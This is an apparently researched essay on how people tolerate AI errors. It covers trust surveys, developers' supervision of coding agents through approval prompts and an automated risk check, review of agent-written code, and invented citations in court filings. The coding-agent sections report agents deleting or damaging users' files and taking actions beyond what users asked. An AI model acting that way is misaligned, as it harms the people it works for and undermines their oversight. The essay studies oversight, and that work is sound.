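|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

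For 2026, Stack Overflow adds up every answer that involves some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025 (the figure in its 2025 survey was 33%). The two figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed. A developer who checks every line because the output is often wrong could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

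The new question is more useful for studying tolerance because it asks under what conditions people accept AI output. Nearly half of the developers say they trust the output only if they can check it, which expresses the norm that "the user must check the output". Only 7% say they would rely on AI for important decisions. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the same developers check when they are busy, or what they do when checking is hard.

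Reported opinions were slightly better in 2026, but this may be because few non-users seem to have answered. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports favourable views among 62% of respondents and 71% of daily users. The share with a very favourable view rose from 23% to 32%. On the question about trust, which about as many people answered, only 74 of 14,304 chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". If similarly few non-users answered the question about opinions, the 62% is best compared with the 71% estimated for 2025, and opinions may have become worse.

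The number of respondents has also fallen, from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. AI is changing who visits, since 64% of respondents in 2026 said they came less often for simple questions. Developers who now take every question to a chatbot may never see the survey, so the sample could be more sceptical of AI than the profession is.

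A smaller survey in February 2026, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, also found that use had grown while doubts persisted. Among almost 900 respondents, 58% used AI at work every day, up from 47% in the 2025 survey. Lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, and weekly users cited it more often than daily users (47% against 38%). Only 1% learned from AI alone. Most also used documentation, search engines or forums, which Stack Overflow interprets as a way of validating the AI's answers.

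### The wider public, and one group over six months

Using AI without trusting it is common outside programming too. The Melbourne and KPMG team (Gillespie and colleagues) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Two thirds used AI regularly and 72% accepted its use, yet 54% were wary of trusting it. People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effect on society, so much of the wariness may concern privacy or jobs rather than the accuracy of its answers. Although use was widespread, 70% thought regulation was necessary, so most people did not want to leave the matter to vendors.

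The team had asked some of the same questions in 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Gillespie and colleagues point out that different people answered each time, so the results show how a country's average changed but not whether any individual became more or less demanding.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Individual changes are hard to track because people dropped out and others joined. At least 15 participants in the second wave were new, and at least 14 of the 23 men in that wave had left by the third. Between the first and third waves, daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 participants to 22 of 23, and the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an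 eight-point scale. On the hardest of four maths problems, fewer than half of the answers were correct, and confidence in them was about 35 percentage points higher than accuracy.

In the first wave, 67% said that using AI for a thesis was cheating. This fell to 39% in the second wave and rose to 70% in the third. The norm may have loosened and tightened again within six months, which would be good evidence against lock-in, but it is at least as likely that different people answered. The study is too small to show which explanation is right. Hümmer and colleagues also ran no statistical tests, had no comparison group, and describe their results as exploratory.

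### Why none of this can show lock-in

Tolerance is locked in if it depends on people's experience with worse systems and persists once they can afford a better one. The diagram experiment tested something close to the first condition, because participants' experiences varied by chance and changed what they would pay. People who had seen more failures accepted the tool less readily, which suggests that seeing failures made them less tolerant.

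The experiment could not test the second condition because participants were never offered a better tool and, unlike a firm, had no templates, contracts or staffing built around the one they used. A larger sample, such as the 1,053 people who reviewed coding commands in another test, gives a more precise estimate but doesn't make it harder for participants to switch. To test the condition, researchers would have to follow people for months while they built their work around one system, then offer them a better one.

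Surveys that run for years last long enough for habits to form, but people's answers depend on both their own standards and the quality of the models. For example, someone might trust a model whenever its error rate is no higher than they are willing to accept.

| Situation | Model's error rate | Highest rate the user accepts | Does the user trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first survey | 10% | 8% | No |
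| The model improves | 5% | 8% | Yes |
| The user's standard drops | 10% | 12% | Yes |
| The model improves and the user becomes stricter | 5% | 4% | No |

Surveys of trust in AI don't separate changes in the model's reliability from changes in users' tolerance for error. Reported trust can rise because the model has improved or because users have become more tolerant, and it can stay low while models improve if users become stricter at the same pace. Users may also take on harder tasks. A developer who used a chatbot for short scripts in 2024 may give an agent a whole application in 2026 and meet as many errors as before, even though the model is much better.

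Researchers have to hold either the models or the standards constant to separate these explanations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found harsher votes on unchanged models, which is evidence that standards rose, at least among people whose only task was to judge answers. An office worker who sees a single answer and has a deadline in an hour may behave differently.

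## How developers supervise coding agents as they gain experience

Nearly half of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey said they trusted AI output if they could easily verify it. Usage records from coding agents help show how much checking developers actually do.

A coding agent is a language model with tools for programming. To fix a login page, for example, it can read and edit the project's files, run commands on the developer's computer and test the result. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one such agent. In its manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it stops and asks the developer to approve or refuse most actions that would edit a file, run a command or use the network.

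To answer a permission prompt well, the developer has to know what the action will do and whether the task needs it, and the prompt may not show either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

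These figures could mean that developers lower their standards, a normalisation of deviance like the one at NASA. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt.

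That switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If it did, the interruption rate within each kind of session would have stayed fixed while the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%. The overall rate could then have risen from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted at a rate of 1% when approving each step and 21% when approving none. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within each kind of session. They may be more watchful, or they may be giving the agent harder work, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges.

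Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some came from users who already had all the help they needed.

The rise in automatic approval is ambiguous for two more reasons. Claude Code started all new users on manual approval at the time, so some may simply have discovered a setting they would have preferred from the first day. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may always have been more willing to delegate.

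There is some evidence that delegating more was sensible. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions led by people with at least intermediate expertise also reached verified success about twice as often as novices' sessions, with Claude grading both expertise and success. However, expertise here meant knowledge of the subject, so someone could be an expert in accounting but new to the agent.

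The same study found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. If developers are getting better at choosing what to supervise, we would expect them to be stricter about plans than about single commands.

### What approval prompts catch

Developers are much stricter about plans than about individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had reported a 93% approval rate and said that so much clicking leads to "approval fatigue".

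Reviewing a plan differs from approving a single command, however. A developer may reject a sound plan because another approach would suit the project better, but will seldom care which command the agent uses to list files. Plans also give the developer more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and displays of proposed file changes are the most informative things agents submit for approval, while most prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

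A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To judge how careful reviewers are, we need to know how many of the dangerous commands they stop.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

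The decline looks like habituation, but habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have formed the habit in their own work, or they may never have read such prompts closely. Anthropic's article doesn't report whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

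The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers stop in their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the test in an article announcing a product change that the result supports.

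An independent experiment produced a much higher figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Their decisions varied with the action, as 30 of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 12 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old timesheet.

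Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and an unwanted action came up every two or three prompts. Any of these could have kept people alert. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but Yan's result makes it hard to argue that people can't supervise an agent through prompts at all.

Developers' own accounts suggest that some become less careful with permission requests over time, though most still look harder at risky ones. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Yet 76.6% said they looked harder at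 requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected the agent when necessary. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so developers may be less careful than these figures suggest.

Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. The same warning applies to the evidence on tolerance, since a developer who repeatedly clicks "approve" has not necessarily decided that the risk is acceptable.

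### From human approval to an automated check

By the summer of 2026 many developers had stopped approving actions one at a time. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the prompts switched off altogether. This can go badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. (Those reports can't show how often automatic approval causes damage, because nobody files a report when nothing happens.)

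On 14 August Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans from human approval to an automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges too risky. According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a tutorial for beginners, every plan started in this mode after an update on 25 September. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

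Anthropic had also run the check on the 1,053 commands shown to the testers. Its totals imply the following results.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised that to 89.6%, because the testers caught only six of the 116 that the check missed. If developers at work are roughly as inattentive as these testers, the change fixed weak supervision.

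Records from real sessions support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But developers chose which mode to use, and they may have used manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

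The speed of the change is evidence against lock-in. Anthropic took only weeks to replace the habit of carelessly clicking through prompts, and it didn't retrain anyone. Google did something similar when it made encrypted connections the default in Chrome. A developer who wants the old prompts back can switch modes with a keystroke.

Some of the old tolerance could still persist. Developers who had already set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, so anyone who had turned off all review could continue without it.

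The standard of comparison may last longer. Anthropic tested whether the check was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This resembles the American rule that clears a medical device if it is as safe as an earlier one. The check was therefore measured against users who carelessly approved uninformative prompts. It beat them easily, but a comparison with developers who saw fewer prompts and clearer explanations would have been more demanding. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the quality of human review matters.

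### Supervising plans and finished code

Developers do more of their supervising before the agent starts and after it finishes when they have fewer prompts to answer, and both stages have their own weaknesses.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced data analysts a coding agent that favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, on each of several decisions. The analysts chose the agent's favoured option on 86% of analytical decisions, against the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't accepting errors, but the result means that a person who approves an agent's plan has not necessarily formed an independent view of it. Claude Code users do reject two plans in five, so they don't simply follow the agent's suggestions.

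Coding agents often submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone can review before accepting. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' first reviews to their latest.

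Yu and colleagues offer several reasons to suspect habituation. Approval of the agents' code rose with each reviewer's experience more than with the date, and the pull requests didn't get smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may also have been writing better code.

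The main argument is that reviewers did more than learn to trust the agents, because they also left fewer comments. Trust alone would have led them to approve more pull requests but inspect each one just as thoroughly. However, a reviewer who reads every line of a better pull request will also find less to comment on, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to insert known faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

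Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written code. If early carelessness had locked in, the share should have stayed high.

The two findings can both be true, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anyone reviewed the code, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did once they started. More pull requests may be getting reviewed while each review becomes more superficial. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for the equivalent in human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' code appeared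 to get more or less independent review than human code depended on whether they counted that developer as an independent reviewer or as the author.

Longer reviews aren't necessarily stricter either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more fixing.

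Even conscientious reviewers may run out of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything the agents produced. To restore full review, a firm in this position would have to hire more reviewers or produce less, because asking people to concentrate would not be enough.

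Some open-source projects have responded with stricter rules. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes policies that generally allow AI-written contributions but require people to disclose AI use, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. Projects with such policies have more disclosure and more extensive reviews, but they may already have been reviewing more carefully before they wrote the policies.

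## Invented citations in court filings

Open-source projects had to write new rules for AI-written contributions, but courts already had a rule that applied to AI-written filings. American lawyers have long had to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports a filing before they sign it. Since 2023, lawyers have submitted filings that cite cases invented by chatbots, and judges have continued to enforce this duty, though their penalties vary widely.

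### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that seemed to help him. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had researched it with ChatGPT. Peter LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, read the brief for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases.

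*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what followed. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, but he assumed ChatGPT could not have made it up. LoDuca and Schwartz then filed what text they had. The *Varghese* text starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different person named Varghese about an overbooked flight from Bangkok.

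Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and write to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel faulted the lawyers for filing ChatGPT's output unchecked and then defending it, but saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March.

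### What Charlotin's database counts

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, was explaining the limits of language models to students when he noticed how little data there was on AI fabrications in court, so he started a database of cases. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

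As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case normally enters only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system invented. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. The database therefore misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge commented. It also misses rulings that never became searchable, which is a smaller problem in the United States than elsewhere. A brief with fifteen invented cases counts once. (There are errors the other way too. The version from January 2026 seems to list one Maryland case twice, under two spellings.)

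| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 |
| May 2026 | more than 1,400 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the second from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the fourth from Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

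A cumulative total keeps growing even when new cases slow down. For 2026, Robert gives counts of 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Recent quarters are always incomplete because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions, so the steep fall in these counts may overstate any real decline.

The four counts for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so about 230 decisions that courts had already issued were added later. Charlotin has had almost eight months since the first quarter of 2026 ended to add decisions from it, but less than two months for the third quarter. If courts had kept up the first quarter's pace, he would by now have logged about 270 more cases for the later quarters than he has. Another 230 late additions would fill most of that gap.

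They may not reach that scale again. In December 2025 Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that keeping up was starting to feel "a bit too much", so his backlog may have been unusually large, and the jump to 979 a month later suggests he cleared much of it quickly. The third quarter's fall could be partly real. The fourth quarter's figure is very weak evidence so far. The evidence that rapid growth has ended is much stronger. As early as May, Scientific American reported Charlotin's view that the list had stopped growing exponentially.

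Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. The Oregon lawyers described below filed their first fake citations in January 2025, and the judge ruled on them that December. A count of decisions from the summer of 2026 therefore reflects how people used chatbots that spring or the year before.

British figures show no sign of a fall. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025. His collection reached 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he writes that he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by then. But Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and the rise from 76 to 100 reflects when he added entries, not when the courts decided them.

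### From $5,000 to six figures

For two years, most fines stayed near the level Castel set. A New York judge who surveyed the cases in April 2025 found that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000, Bloomberg Law reports. Since then, courts have imposed the largest penalties by making lawyers pay for the time their opponents spent exposing the fake citations.

| Case | Date | What the lawyers had to pay | Other consequences |
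|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | June 2023 | $5,000 between two lawyers and their firm | Letters to the judges falsely named |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $15,500, plus $94,704 in the other side's fees and costs | Client's claims dismissed for good |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 | |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | March 2026 | $15,000 each, plus the other side's full fees and double costs | Referral to the chief judge for possible discipline |

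The Oregon case was a family fight over a winery. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. When the other side pointed this out, the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, deleted the false material and refiled the arguments it had supported, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) shows that most of the $110,000 was compensation, though news outlets often call it a fine. A local lawyer who had taken no meaningful part in the case owed 15% of the fees. The client had been suing for $12 million, so the $110,000 was a secondary issue for her.

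*Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide by the legal-data company Vaquill AI, explains how the judge reached $15,500. Oregon's Court of Appeals had just set penalties of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation, and the judge applied them to 15 cases and 8 quotations. The judge added the fees because a known penalty might not deter anyone, remarking that "attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living".

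A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a brief costs a lawyer $900 (three hours at $300 an hour) and that skipping the check carries a 1 in 10 chance of a fine. If the fine is $5,000, skipping the check costs $500 on average, so a lawyer who cared only about money would save $400 by not checking. A $15,000 fine would raise that average to $1,500, making it cheaper to check.

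In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, a Sixth Circuit case that began with a dispute about a town's fireworks show, the judges counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. They ordered the two lawyers to explain how they had checked their briefs and whether they had used AI. The lawyers replied that the order was void. Bush (2026) justified fining them $15,000 each partly on the ground that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". The law firm Dinsmore's summary, *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, puts the total above $100,000, but the opinion sets only the fines and leaves the fees for later. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. The court did not need that finding, because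 lawyers have a duty to check citations whatever their source.

These penalties are unusual. Of the 50 latest decisions that Charlotin listed in late January 2026, 30 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers, and the other two involved a prosecutor and a judge. Only four ended in an order to pay money, and warnings were much more common. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes a firm that avoided any formal sanction by admitting the error and promising to train its staff. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a Seventh Circuit majority responded to a brief full of erroneous citations with a reminder to take care, although a dissent called for sanctions.

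Courts have refused to accept invented citations but have often forgiven the people who filed them. Even so, courts may be stricter now than they were before chatbots. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that misquoting a real case almost never led to a sanction until AI made judges sensitive to it.

### Old duties and new filing rules

The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring everyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the result. Several of the 13 respondents to its consultation argued that lawyers already had to file accurate documents, and the court dropped the idea. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Elrod (2026) recounts this history while using the existing rules to sanction a lawyer whose reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations.

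Other courts have added reminders or extra steps. The federal court for southern Texas issued a standing order in May 2025 telling lawyers and self-represented people to check AI output. Some judges impose conditions on individual offenders. One in Montana ordered a man representing himself to file a paper copy of every authority he cited, and one in Georgia required a lawyer to swear in every filing that he had personally checked the citations. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) proposes requiring everyone to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite.

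The paper copies are the strongest of these measures, because a lawyer can't copy a case that doesn't exist. A signed certificate is weaker, because LoDuca had already declared under penalty of perjury that the contents of the *Mata* brief were true, even though the brief cited invented cases.

English judges have also relied on existing duties. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who cite fake cases risk sanctions ranging from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings or referral to the police. It referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and said that guidance alone had not been enough.

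In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court, apparently after an AI answer appeared in an ordinary internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Because search engines now show AI answers, even people who would never ask a chatbot for a precedent can come across an invented one.

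### Better models, frightened lawyers or subtler errors

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, since he regards fabrication as largely technical. He also thinks people exaggerate the problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His opinion deserves some weight because he has developed a citation checker, and his business would benefit from alarm about fabrication.

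More lawyers are also using AI, which makes a flat count of caught fabrications more impressive. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If many more filings now involve AI but the number of caught fabrications has stopped rising, the share of those filings caught with an invented case has probably fallen.

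The best evidence against Charlotin's explanation is a Princeton study by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Fabrication fell a lot after GPT-3.5 but did not fall steadily after that. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong, a significant step backwards. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations has about a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong citation, if the errors are independent.

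OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Newer models have since replaced it, but many court decisions from 2026 concern documents that people wrote while it was current. Better free models therefore seem an unlikely reason for a decline early in 2026. Paid tools may have improved more, as may software that checks citations before filing. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web, it caught every nonexistent case they had planted. Any effect of newer models on accuracy will mostly show up in future decisions.

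Publicity and the larger financial penalties lawyers now face could plausibly deter them from citing invented cases, but the early record is discouraging. Willison guessed in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would prevent repeats, but two years later he counted 20 new cases in a single month. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more in the next sentence.

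Fear of sanctions should have even less effect on people representing themselves, who seldom appear in court twice and seldom pay much. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's judges were not imposing large fines on them. If deterrence explains the fall, cases involving lawyers should have dropped much faster than cases involving the self-represented, whereas better free models would have reduced both. Charlotin records who used the AI in each case, so somebody could make this comparison once the late decisions have been added.

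The third explanation is that people are filing as much false law as before, but in a form that is harder to catch. A database search exposes an invented case within seconds, but an opponent has to read a real case to notice that it was cited for a point it never decided. Elrod wrote in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who covered up fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks, leaving the false statements in the brief.

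Of the 50 decisions in Charlotin's list from January 2026, 47 involved at least one invention, and the other three involved only misquotation, misstatement or outdated law. Either subtle errors were rare or judges rarely caught them, and the database can't show which because it includes only errors that courts caught. To find out, researchers would have to read every case cited in a random sample of filings. They would also need a sample from before 2022, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had chatbots. GPT-5's checks found more than ten genuine citation slips in briefs filed between 2012 and 2021.

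All three explanations may be partly true. The shift to subtler errors matters most for tolerance, because a court could accept more false law while believing the problem was shrinking.

### Why courts could hold the line

Courts had several advantages over the office that dismissed its second reader. Whether a case exists has a definite answer, and both sides can look it up. The sub-postmasters accused on the basis of Horizon data had no such access to Fujitsu's error logs. A named person also signs each filing, so it is clear who is responsible for it.

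Above all, opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations. Opponents pointed out the problem in *Mata* and in Oregon, and a footnote in the city's brief prompted the Sixth Circuit's inquiry. A lawyer who finds a fake citation may win the argument and recover the cost of finding it. The judge can then punish the offender without new legislation or a redesign of the software. The sanctions fall on whoever filed the document, and whether the vendor should also be held responsible is a separate question.

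This strictness makes extra work for courts and honest litigants. The Sixth Circuit's judges had to verify every citation in three appeals. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, complained that one of the country's busiest courts had few resources to spare for finding fake citations. Better access to case law would make checking easier. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers and many opinions are available only to paying subscribers.

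People without lawyers are the most exposed. They account for 64 of the 100 entries in Lee's British collection, and nearly half of the 100 come from employment tribunals and the lowest tier of other tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer. If neither side can afford a legal database, an invented case may go unnoticed unless the judge looks for it, and a busy judge may not. Judges can also introduce errors. Bloomberg Law reports that a senator criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings after AI errors. The parties first see a ruling when it comes out, so they may have to appeal to get an error corrected.

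Most legal work never reaches a judge. If a lawyer asks a chatbot whether a tenant can recover her deposit and then tells her she can't, that advice may rely on a case that doesn't exist. The tenant has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the landlord wouldn't benefit from correcting it.

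## How courts and legislators have treated AI errors since 2023

If the tenant learned that her lawyer had relied on an invented case, she could complain about the lawyer. She would find it harder to hold the company behind the chatbot responsible, because the company will have warned users that its answers may be wrong. In 2025 such warnings helped defeat a defamation claim in an American court. However, a Canadian tribunal and two German courts have held companies responsible for false statements by their automated systems. The European Union passed a law requiring some AI systems to be accurate, but it has postponed that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

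### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Walters, who was not a party to that case, sued OpenAI for defamation. In January 2024 the court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss his claim, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

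Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, goes through the judge's reasons:

- **No statement of fact.** A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and had seen several warnings. The lawsuit was also more recent than the information available to that version of ChatGPT. Riehl doubted the answer and established within 90 minutes that it was false.
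- **No proof of negligence.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to fabricate. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took".
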